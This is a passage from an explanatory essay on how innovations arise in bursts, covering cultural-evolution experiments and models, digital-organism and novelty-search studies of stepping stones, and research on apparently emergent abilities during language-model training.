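Researchers can change one condition at a time in a laboratory study, but not when they analyse past contests. In *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, Derex and Brand describe two main designs. In a transmission chain, participants attempt a task one after another, each learning from the one before, and researchers check whether later participants do better than the first. In a closed group, several people work on the task together for the whole session and can look at each other's solutions, while others work alone for comparison. Both designs need a task that can be scored, for example by how far a paper aeroplane flies.

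In one chain experiment, by Morgan and colleagues, each participant had five minutes to learn stone knapping from the previous one. Across five conditions, some saw only the finished flakes, some watched silently, and others received increasingly full teaching, up to spoken instruction. Those who were taught made more flakes and wasted less stone, and speech helped most. Derex and Brand add that later studies with other tools have not consistently found the same benefit. In any chain, one person who ignores or misunderstands the lesson can also lose everything that earlier participants worked out.

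Many of these tasks ask people to improve something that already exists. Derex and Brand call them optimisation tasks and point out that they exclude the creation of new tools. In 2015, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd used a computer game that lets players create new tools. Players start with six basic resources and combine them to make new items, which they can then combine further. A stone tool leads to an axe, the axe provides logs, and the logs become a totem pole. Players score for each discovery as well as for the totem, so the intermediate items are stepping stones in the strict sense. Groups built more complex totems in 45-minute sessions than anyone working alone.

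### What people already know

Derex and Brand recommend unfamiliar tasks, because differences in prior knowledge make the results hard to interpret. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) studied prior knowledge itself. Semantic knowledge is knowledge of what things are and how people typically use them, such as knowing that sharp stones cut. The researchers ran a ten-minute online version of the totem game with 1,243 participants. Everyone began with six items and could discover up to 178 more.

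Half of the participants saw pictures of recognisable objects, such as a stone or a branch. The other half saw abstract symbols, with the same hidden rules about which combinations worked. Within each half, some people played alone and others played in groups of six whose members could look up each other's discoveries. Of those who saw pictures, 210 played alone and 414 played in groups. Of those who saw symbols, 211 played alone and 408 played in groups. The researchers also ran bots, simple programs that chose combinations at random.

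Random search becomes less effective as a player makes discoveries. If a combination can contain one, two or three items, with repeats, then *n* items allow

*n* + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6

combinations. This gives 83 possibilities for the six starting items, 285 for ten items and 1,770 for twenty. Only a small fraction of them produce anything.

Yaman and colleagues estimated that groups with pictures found about 1.7 times as many different items as groups with symbols (β = 0.55, where a coefficient β multiplies the expected number of discoveries by *e*^β). People who played alone with pictures made about 1.4 times as many discoveries as the bots (β = 0.34). People who played with symbols, whether alone or in groups, did no better than the bots.

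Players who had the pictures tried fewer combinations, and after a success they tended to try something similar next. They also preferred to combine things with different meanings, such as something that cuts and something to hold, which are both needed for an axe. In a companion simulation, populations whose members could both copy others and learn which items go together accumulated about twice as many items as populations whose members could only copy.

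An innovation can therefore look very different from everything before it and still be easy for someone with the right knowledge to find. An axe resembles neither a stone nor a stick, but a player who knows what axes are may try combining the two within a minute. A player who sees symbols in place of the objects has no reason to choose that combination over dozens of others.

However, the size of the effect depends on the game. Its designers chose combinations that make sense in the real world, so ordinary knowledge helped players find them. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can also lead people to overlook solutions that seem unreasonable. Players had only ten minutes to learn the logic of unfamiliar symbols, so the result does not show that people without prior knowledge would always have to guess.

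### Who can see whose work

In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested how information flow within a group affects discovery. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six tried to make a cure for an imaginary virus from six ingredients. The most effective cures required two intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could see each other's solutions throughout. Other groups were split into three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*, an article on social networks.

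*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58 per cent of members of partially connected groups found the most complex cures, while nobody in the fully connected groups did. Full connection made the groups too uniform, because people who can all see the best solution so far tend to build on it and may never look for another. Separate pairs can follow different routes and combine what they have found when members move between pairs.

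An observer who tracked only the best score might see a jump when the two routes met. Someone could have seen the parts beforehand, but only by watching both pairs and knowing that A and B belonged together. Something similar may happen between societies. *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* (Derex and Mesoudi) reviews models in which contact between long-separated groups brings rapid cultural change, because each group has ideas that the other can combine with its own.

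This result depended on the design of the experiment, in which early discoveries led players along separate paths and the best cures required combining both. Isolation is less useful when there is nothing to gain from combining separate lines of work. Derex and Mesoudi also point out that occasional contact may not be enough to pass on skills that are hard to learn, since people often need several demonstrations and many attempts. In the models they review that include both effects, an intermediate level of connection works best because it lets groups preserve their skills without all becoming alike.

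### How the task shapes the answer

Researchers often picture a task as a landscape in which each point is a possible design and its height is the score. If the landscape is a broad, smooth hill, a person can reach the top through small improvements alone. If it has several peaks with low ground between them, small changes can leave a person stuck on a lower peak. For example, a kite in a game might fly fairly well with a one-metre tail, very well with a four-metre tail, and badly with any length in between. A player who starts at one metre and changes the length by ten centimetres at a time will always go back to one metre. Only a leap reaches the better design, and it can take a very long time to happen if the intermediate lengths earn nothing.

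In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) gave people tasks whose scores had either wide or narrow peaks. When the peak is narrow, a design that is almost right scores no better than one that is far off, so the score doesn't guide people towards the peak. People who worked alone found the narrow-peaked tasks harder. Those who could copy others did almost equally well on both, because only one person had to find the peak. A group's performance may therefore hide how difficult the original discovery was.

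The MathWorks scoring rule favoured small changes. As Miu sets it out, a lower score was better, and

score = *k*₁ × result + *k*₂ × *e*^(*k*₃ × running time) + *k*₄ × (complexity above a limit),

where the *k*s are fixed weights and the last one is tiny. The second term falls whenever a program runs faster, however slight the change. An entrant could copy the leader, make it a fraction quicker and take the lead without solving the problem any better.

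A different rule would have produced a different ratio from the same programs. Successful tweaks gained 0.0003 on average on the rescaled measure, so if the organisers had recognised a new leader only when it improved the score by at least 0.001, at most about a third of those tweaks could have qualified. Entrants would probably have responded by saving up several tweaks and submitting them together, and some of those entries would have looked like leaps.

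The way researchers choose laboratory tasks introduces a further bias. Derex and Brand advise that a task should be too hard to solve in a few attempts but easy enough for groups to improve during the session, and that researchers should run a pilot to check. This advice is sensible for hour-long sessions, but it tends to exclude problems on which people make no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeed. Participants also usually receive an exact score, whereas a person choosing which canoe to copy has to judge whether speed, capacity or durability matters most.

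These studies are therefore better for identifying causes than for estimating how common leaps are. When the rules stay the same and only the pictures change, a difference in discoveries is good evidence that prior knowledge matters. The ratio of 16 to 1 comes from a contest in which entrants could see all the code and the scoring rule counted every slight improvement. To apply it to stone tools, archaeologists would need to know which small changes made a tool work better and which spoiled it. Modern knappers could test part of this by making the intermediate forms and measuring how well they cut.

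## How steady invention produces bursts and why stepping stones matter

Inventions can come in bursts even when nothing outside changes and people stay equally inventive. A burst of new tools therefore doesn't require a change in the climate or the human brain, the kinds of causes people tend to look for. Kolodny and colleagues showed this in 2015 with a computer model of a small population that invents, combines and forgets tools. Many earlier models treated inventions like genetic mutations, arriving at a constant rate regardless of earlier inventions. The researchers knew of no earlier model that had produced long quiet periods separated by bursts.

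### Leaps, toolkits and combinations

The model follows *N* people through many time steps, each of which can stand for a generation. Groundbreaking tools come from lucky leaps, the coincidences and far-fetched analogies mentioned earlier. Each person has the same small probability *P* of making a lucky leap in each step, so the population averages *N* × *P* leaps per step, regardless of how many tools it already has.

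Each leap, such as the fishing net, makes a set of related tools worth inventing. Kolodny and colleagues call this set the leap's toolkit. In the simulations, people are typically at least ten times as likely to invent a toolkit item as to make a leap, so they find these tools quickly.

People also try combining a new leap with tools they already have. Only some combinations work, and people discard the rest at once. Suppose leaps combine only with other leaps and one pair in five is useful. The 11th leap then has ten partners and yields two useful combinations on average, while the 101st yields twenty. Later leaps therefore set off larger bursts than earlier ones.

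People can also forget a tool by chance, though this is less likely when more of them know it. If they forget a leap, its toolkit and combinations go with it, so a population can lose dozens of tools at once without any outside shock. A forgotten toolkit item usually returns soon, because the leap that made it useful is still there, but a forgotten leap may take a long time to replace. A population also keeps fewer tools when knowledge is less widely shared. If a tenth of a population of 100 know every tool and the rest know only half of them, the population keeps about as many tools as one of fewer than 75 people who all know every tool.

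When the environment changes, people lose tools that no longer have a use. In one simulation, the environment switched between two states about once every 10,000 steps, and in another about once every 100. With rare switches, people accumulated specialised tools and lost a large part of them at each change, whereas with frequent switches they accumulated tools that worked in both environments and lost much less.

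Kolodny and colleagues added these processes one at a time. With leaps alone, tools appeared singly and their average number grew linearly. Adding toolkits made tools appear in bursts. Adding combinations made the bursts larger as the repertoire grew, and average growth became polynomial or exponential, depending on whether people could build new combinations out of old ones. When people also forgot tools by chance, the number of tools usually levelled off where losses balanced gains.

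### A worked example

In a 2016 paper, Kolodny and colleagues describe a simulated population of 20 people, each with a 0.0008 probability of making a leap per step. The population makes 20 × 0.0008 = 0.016 leaps per step, or one in about 62 steps. A toolkit contains between 1 and 21 tools, 11 on average, and people invent them so quickly that the toolkit fills up almost immediately. The simulation therefore typically produces about 62 quiet steps followed by a burst of about 11 related tools.

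The gaps between leaps vary widely, although the probability of a leap never changes. The chance that *g* steps pass without one is about *e*^(−0.016*g*). About one gap in seven lasts ten steps or fewer, and about one in 25 lasts more than 200. A constant rate therefore regularly produces two bursts close together after a long gap, which an archaeologist might mistake for evidence that people had become more inventive.

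The bursts occur because people find related tools much faster than they make leaps. If the two took almost the same time, the tools in one toolkit would appear gradually until the next leap, and the curve would look much smoother. Bursts are also harder to see in a long record. This population makes about 1,600 leaps in 100,000 steps, so the separate bursts would be too small to see on a graph of the whole period.

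The example is less reliable as a guide to how many tools such a population can keep. For these settings, the paper's equations give an equilibrium of 400 leaps and 2,200 toolkit items, but its simulation settled near 480 tools in total. A misprint in one of the rates might explain the difference. Regardless of the exact numbers, bursts appear wherever leaps are rare and related tools follow quickly.

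### Innovations that change the rates

Bursts of a dozen tools are too small to explain the greatest changes in human history, such as the beginning of farming. In the 2016 model, some leaps can therefore change the model's settings. A new way of getting food can multiply the population by 1.2 to 1.6. An invention such as writing can make people less likely to forget things, which multiplies the rate of loss by 0.5 to 0.9.

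With leaps and toolkits only, the number of tools at balance is proportional to *N*² divided by the rate of loss. Population size (*N*) is squared because more people both invent more and forget less. If the population grows by 40 per cent, the number of tools nearly doubles (1.4² = 1.96). A 30 per cent cut in the rate of loss raises the number of tools by 43 per cent. The number of combinations is proportional to *N*⁴, so 40 per cent growth in population would almost quadruple it. After an innovation that enlarges the population or reduces loss, the population has far fewer tools than it can now sustain, and it gains them rapidly until it approaches the new balance.

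These innovations are extremely rare. In one simulation, which began with 80 people, about one leap in 40,000 raised the population, or one every 6,250 steps on average. Kolodny and colleagues show two runs with identical settings. In the first, the innovations came far apart, so the number of tools rose in jumps separated by long plateaus. In the second, they came closer together, so the population never reached a plateau and the number of tools rose smoothly. No one could have predicted from the settings alone which pattern a run would produce.

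The extension relies on the assumption that larger populations support more culture, which may not hold for every kind of technology. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, modelled tools whose parts affect one another, so that changing one part can spoil or improve the rest. They compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger population generally accumulated more improvement when the parts were few and mostly independent. When the parts were many and interacted strongly, the larger population still produced better individual tools but no longer consistently accumulated more improvement. With such tools, copying errors did more damage, and learners found it harder to identify the best person to copy. A rise in population may therefore lead to much less growth in the number of tools for something like a bow,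 whose stave, string and arrows have to suit each other, than for a collection of separate implements.

### Outside causes and contact between groups

The same model can represent outside causes. Kolodny and colleagues point out that Klein's proposed mutation would appear as an increase in the leap probability. A change in climate would make some tools useless and create openings for others.

Contact between populations can also cause a burst. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated separate populations that made their own leaps and then exchanged a few migrants, in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*. If two populations have ten leaps each and none in common, one migrant who knows all ten from their own population makes 10 × 10 = 100 new pairs possible. When migrants were rare, each arrival set off a burst, and the number of tools then gradually returned to its old level as people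 forgot tools faster than they could replace them. Frequent migration kept the number permanently higher.

These simulations probably exaggerate the size of the bursts, because Creanza and colleagues assumed that every combination was useful and, in most runs, that each migrant knew all the core technology of the old population. They made the first assumption to illustrate how large the effect could be.

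### Copying without rare leaps

A burst does not even require a rare invention. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, modelled people who repeatedly choose between versions of the same thing. Apart from random errors in judging quality, the probability that somebody chooses a particular version is proportional to

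*p*^*J* × *e*^(*βU*).

Here *p* is the share of people who already use a version and *U* is its quality. The exponent *J* measures how strongly people favour what is popular, and *β* measures how clearly they see which version is better. At every step, a small fixed share of people also modify a version, which changes its quality by a random amount, up or down. Most of these changes are modest, and no separate process produces large ones.

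When *J* = 1, people copy each version in proportion to its popularity. With *J* at or below 1, quality improves steadily. Above 1, popular versions have an additional advantage, and a better version can fail simply because only one person uses it. To win at least one of the next *N* choices on average, a new version must be better than the established one by at least

(*J* − 1) × ln(*N* − 1) ÷ *β*.

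Suppose 1,000 people have *β* = 0.25 and modifications change quality with a standard deviation of 1. With *J* = 1 there is no barrier, so any improvement can spread, and about half of all modifications are improvements. With *J* = 1.05 the barrier is 1.4, and about one modification in twelve exceeds it. With *J* = 1.1 the barrier is 2.8, and only about one in 350 does. A slight increase in conformity can therefore make improvements that spread rare, even when invention is steady. People then stay with one version for a long time, until a much better one appears and most of them switch.

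If conformity is strong enough, improvement stops altogether. The researchers' formula gives a limit of about *J* = 1.35 for a large population with *β* = 0.25. This is only a rough guide, because jumps still occurred at *J* = 1.5 in their simulations, in which people made errors in judging quality.

Vidiella and colleagues also found a possible warning sign. Shortly before a jump, the versions in use became more varied in quality, and the variation fell again afterwards. The pattern was clear in the average of 108 jumps. But they identified the jumps first and then looked at what came before them, so the result does not show how often variation rises without a jump following.

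Long quiet periods can have causes other than conformity. Premo and Kuhn (2010), in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, simulated 100 groups of up to 25 people. Whenever a group died out, half of a neighbouring group moved into its territory. No version of any trait was better than another, and new versions arose only through copying errors. The rate at which groups died out strongly affected both the diversity of traits and the pace of change, and some results resembled those of conformist copying. The slow change in early stone tools may therefore partly reflect short-lived groups, so the toolmakers need not have been unimaginative or unusually attached to tradition.

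### Why one curve fits several causes

These models can produce the same curve because it shows only the combined result of several processes. The number of tools rises faster if people invent more or forget less, and the curve doesn't show which happened. A single burst also has few features to match, mainly the length of the quiet period and the height of the rise, and each model has enough adjustable settings to fit them.

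Evidence beyond the curve can help separate the causes. If a lucky leap caused a burst, most of the new tools should share a use or a principle with one groundbreaking tool. If contact caused it, some of the tools should have older counterparts in another region, and some of the gains may fade. If a better food supply caused it, the new way of getting food should come first, then more people, then a wider range of tools. But the plausible dates for the faster growth in stone tool complexity span hundreds of thousands of years, so archaeologists can rarely establish the order of these changes.

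Kolodny and colleagues propose comparing populations of different sizes to explain sudden losses of tools. Losses concentrated in small populations suggest chance forgetting, while losses in large and small populations alike suggest that the environment changed. A tool that is no longer useful disappears however many people know about it.

A burst of new tools is therefore weak evidence for a change in the brain or the climate. Neither the leap model nor the copying model rules out such changes, and Kolodny and colleagues think culture, environment and genes probably all contributed to the largest shifts.

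### How long it takes to find three parts

In the leap model, people keep a useful tool until they forget it or it stops being useful, and later inventions can build on it. Keeping intermediate results can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a device needs three parts, and each trial has a 0.01 probability of producing the part the inventor is looking for. If the inventor keeps each part and then looks for the next, the average wait is 100 trials per part, or 300 in total.

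Now suppose that each part is useless alone, so the inventor throws it away. All three must then turn up in the same trial. If they arise independently, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the average wait is 1,000,000 trials. For *k* parts, each with probability *p*, the average wait is *k*/*p* when the inventor keeps each part and 1/*p*^*k* when the inventor doesn't, so the difference grows very quickly with the number of parts.

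In an intermediate case, one part is useful alone but the other two are useful only as a pair, so the average wait is 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 trials. The missing stepping stone makes the search about 34 times as long as when every part can be kept, but it is still about a hundred times shorter than finding all three together. Real searches are also less strict than the million-trial case, because people may keep a useless part for a while before discarding it.

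Someone who counts only finished devices sees none for a long time and then one, whether or not the inventor keeps the parts. After 250 trials, one workshop might have two parts on a shelf and another might have none, but neither would have finished a device. An observer would have to check the shelves to tell which workshop was close to success.

### Rewarding simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used digital organisms to test how much stepping stones matter. These organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for space and processing time, which serves as their energy. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and began with identical copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform any logic operations.

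Organisms could gain more energy by performing up to nine logic functions on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a one wherever they match. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, correctly coordinated with other instructions. The simplest functions multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

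The researchers then varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations without intermediate rewards tried about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations where every function earned energy, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. Fifty failures do not prove that EQU could never evolve this way, because a true success rate of 6 per cent would still produce 50 failures in a row about one time in twenty. But the difference from 23 successes is far too large to be chance, and it agrees with the results of Arthur and Polak's circuit program, which also needed simpler goals along the way.

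No single stepping stone was essential to evolving EQU. At least one population evolved it under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions. When every function earned energy, each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents whose offspring first performed EQU. Populations also took different routes to EQU, with between 51 and 721 genetic changes along the way.

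In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent, through a single mutation. EQU multiplied the organism's reward by 32, but the same mutation destroyed a simpler function that had multiplied it by 4, so the reward rose by a factor of 32 ÷ 4 = 8. The organism's program had 60 instructions, of which 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The reward therefore jumped even though the program changed little. In all 23 populations, the first organism with EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, and almost everything that EQU needed was already in place.

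Some routes also included harmful mutations. In the traced population, the mutation just before EQU removed another simple function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this version of the program. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, it lost the ability. The same happened in two other populations. Lenski and colleagues call such mutations stepping-stones, but natural selection did not keep them for any benefit of their own. They survived just long enough for the next mutation to occur. This is plausible for one harmful mutation but much less so for a long series.

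One objection is that the experiment made success likely by rewarding useful intermediate functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since it explains complex features as modifications of simpler ones that were already useful. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the experiment cannot show how often useful intermediate forms exist outside it, because the researchers chose the functions and set the rewards.

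### Stepping stones that do not resemble the goal

Lenski and colleagues knew which functions were simpler than EQU, but inventors often do not know what the intermediate steps will be. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that such steps are hard to recognise in advance because they seldom resemble what they lead to. Their example is the vacuum tube. The first computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the history of the tubes had nothing to do with computers, and nobody looking for things that resembled a computer would have chosen a vacuum tube.

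Stanley and Lehman argue that rewarding similarity to a goal can prevent people from reaching it. They call a problem deceptive when steps that seem to lead towards the goal reach a dead end. One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven toy tube that tightens when somebody tries to pull their fingers out. They can escape only by first pushing their fingers further in.

The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. One line of pictures ended in something that looked like a skull. When researchers had a program select pictures for similarity to the skull, the program failed to reproduce it in 30,000 generations. In slides from 2014, Stanley explains that the pictures that had led to the skull did not look like one. In a dissertation that Stanley supervised, Woolley (2012) reports an image experiment with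 the same lesson.

The comparison somewhat favors the visitors, because any interesting picture would have counted as a success for them, while the program had to produce the skull. Visitors might also have failed if they had been required to breed that same skull from scratch. The experiment is good evidence that similarity to the skull was a poor guide to producing it, but it does not show that free exploration reliably reaches a chosen goal.

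In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) made a fairer comparison by judging every method by the same goal. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One method favoured robots that finished close to the exit. Another, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier ones had. A control method selected robots at random. The mazes contained dead ends near the exit, where a robot could score well for closeness but go no further.

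In the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal worked in only 3 runs and random selection in 4, so rewarding closeness was no more useful than chance. In an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded every time, but rewarding closeness took roughly 56,000 attempts, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Random selection solved that maze in 21 of 40 runs.

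Novelty search's advantage depended on the maze's walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the harder maze, so robots could reach new places by wandering into empty space, without learning to navigate. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost when there are few restrictions, and proposes that people guide it.

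Measuring novelty by finishing position might also have helped, since the task was to reach a particular place. Lehman and Stanley checked this by describing each robot's behaviour with up to 200 points along its route, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently. A very coarse description that divided the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower. The result is therefore fairly robust for an enclosed maze, but Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results do not show how common deceptive problems are.

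Whether a stepping stone resembles its result also depends on how many steps separate them. In the programming contests, most entries that took the lead were tweaks of the previous leader, and each digital organism that first performed EQU was nearly identical to its parent. Distant ancestors are usually much less similar. A vacuum tube looks different from a computer because many inventions separate them. Resemblance also depends on whether a researcher compares instructions or abilities. The parents of the first EQU organisms had almost the same instructions as their offspring but could not perform EQU.

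Stanley claims in his slides that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product", which is too strong if it includes the last few steps. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) makes the more careful claim that stepping stones may not look more and more like the solution, and that nobody knows them in advance. The evidence supports this claim better. The claim also suggests keeping a varied collection of intermediate results without deciding beforehand which will matter. Go-Explore, a method described in POET, stores such a collection, returns to the items in it and explores further from each.

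### Dividing a goal into parts

*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) tested whether a search could solve deceptive problems without deliberately collecting different solutions. One of the problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. A route that covers 63 squares scores almost perfectly, but it may be so different from any complete tour that small changes will never turn it into one.

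Boldi and colleagues divided the board into regions and scored each route separately in each one, rather than using only the total. To choose a route for further development, their method puts the regions in a new random order, keeps the routes with the best score in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and continues until one remains. A route with a mediocre total can survive because it is excellent in one region.

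They compared this with MAP-Elites, a widely used method that keeps the best solution of each of many kinds. Over ten runs of each method, the divided score produced longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites when the board had 16 or 64 regions. They also applied it to a deceptive maze, with separate scores for progress in different areas. Every version with more than one score found the exit, but the version with a single score did not. MAP-Elites also found it, but more slowly.

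The results weaken the claim that searchers must abandon their goals to solve deceptive problems. At least part of the difficulty comes from reducing all progress to a single number, which hides solutions that are excellent in one respect but poor overall. But the method requires a description of the goal that is clear enough to divide into parts. A chessboard is easy to divide into regions, but the engineers who developed the first vacuum tubes had no description of a computer that they could have used to score partial progress.

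## Jumps during the training of AI models

A single score can hide partial progress in a language model, just as it can in a knight's tour. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the apparent jumps in these models come from the scoring method. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. In one, a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did far better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion.

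By this definition, nobody can foresee an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues give an example in which developers misjudged why a model failed. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar design, later beat chance on the same test.

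### Jumps made by the scoring rule

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *p*^10.

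| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter over the table, while the success rate rises more than eightfold. At lower accuracies, the success rate barely changes. A model that gets half the steps right completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. A test with 100 such tasks would therefore record no successes about nine times in ten, and the model would look the same as one that could not do any of the steps.

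Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models' accuracy appeared to jump with size when an answer had to match exactly. When the researchers counted how many symbols were wrong in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models got more answers right than chance would predict.

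"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported there were measured with one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. Jumps in the LaMDA models' scores disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also created a jump on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

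### Why a different score does not settle the matter

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, and that it did so in some well-known cases. Other jumps may have other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities.

An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the right one. If somebody needs all ten steps of a laboratory procedure to work, an increase in the success rate from 0.35 to 0.90 is a large practical change, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly. But testers can anticipate this kind of jump by measuring the steps separately. The formula is only a rough guide, because errors are not independent, and a model that corrects its mistakes would do better than *p*^10.

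Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because some of their examples were classification tasks with no chain of steps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. They could not use this decline to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

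Other researchers have found sharp changes on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Both measures began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This is weaker evidence than a jump, since a curve that starts flat and then climbs slowly also has a turning point. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, changed sharply together, which a single badly chosen score is unlikely to explain.

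Researchers also disagree about how to recognise a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score that divides the total rise across a family of models by a typical difference between neighbouring ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The differences are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for a jump, even though the last model scored 70 points more than the one before.

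### Sharp changes within a single run

Most of this evidence compares separately trained models. Baherwani and colleagues instead followed individual Pythia training runs and recorded the probability that each checkpoint assigned to the correct next token. This measure has no cutoff that could create a jump. The probability stayed very small for much of training and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

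The same happened on four tasks: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The timing varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned sooner on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the string.

A continuous measure can still hide early progress. An increase in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on a graph that runs from 0 to 1, yet it halves the loss on that token, from 13.8 to 6.9. The probability curves alone therefore cannot rule out gradual progress that starts long before the visible rise.

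Baherwani and colleagues also tested what was missing just before the jump. They gave the same text to the last checkpoint without an ability and the first one with it, and recorded how each attention head in the later model distributed its attention over the tokens. They then ran the earlier model again, forcing one head at a time to use the later model's distribution and changing nothing else.

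This let them rank the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token. When they replaced the top 16 together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance, so the ability appeared sooner than it had in normal training. Replacing fewer heads had a smaller effect. The earlier model could evidently already use the relevant tokens when it attended to them, and it mainly lacked the right attention pattern.

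The experiment does not show that the ability was available long in advance, because the two checkpoints were only 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. The researchers also picked the heads by their effect on the test text, which may make the replacement look somewhat more effective than it would be on new text.

They used single examples because different examples of the same task jumped at different training steps, so an average over many copying problems would rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them. The examples partly shared an underlying mechanism. In the largest model they studied, about 23 per cent of the heads that mattered for either of two copying problems mattered for both, compared with about 5 per cent for heads chosen at random.

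### Why attention patterns can take so long to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks that do have one. In one task, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit indicates whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. The model has to learn which three inputs matter for each output.

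The total loss stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops. Each drop came when the model learned which inputs determined one output bit. In one case, two attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the right inputs within 500 training steps. When the researchers biased every head towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The model was therefore slow to find the right inputs but learned the arithmetic easily.

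The task became much harder with more inputs. With 32 inputs, models made little progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one input or on all of them. This may be because training has to distinguish the right set of inputs from far more alternatives in the cases between, even though it does not test the sets one by one. There are 32 possible sets of one input and one set of all 32, but about 601 million sets of 16.

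In a second task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The pattern was equally simple for rows of any length, but the model went longer without progress when the rows were longer. With 512 cells, it learned nothing in 10,000 steps, but it began to improve after about 100 steps when its attention was biased towards the right cells.

These results give a concrete reason for some jumps, but all the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more advanced abilities in larger models depend on attention patterns in the same way.

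### Random seeds and misleading averages

Developers seldom train a large model more than once, so they rarely see how much chance affects the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. For one task, they trained models of each size with 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely could not.

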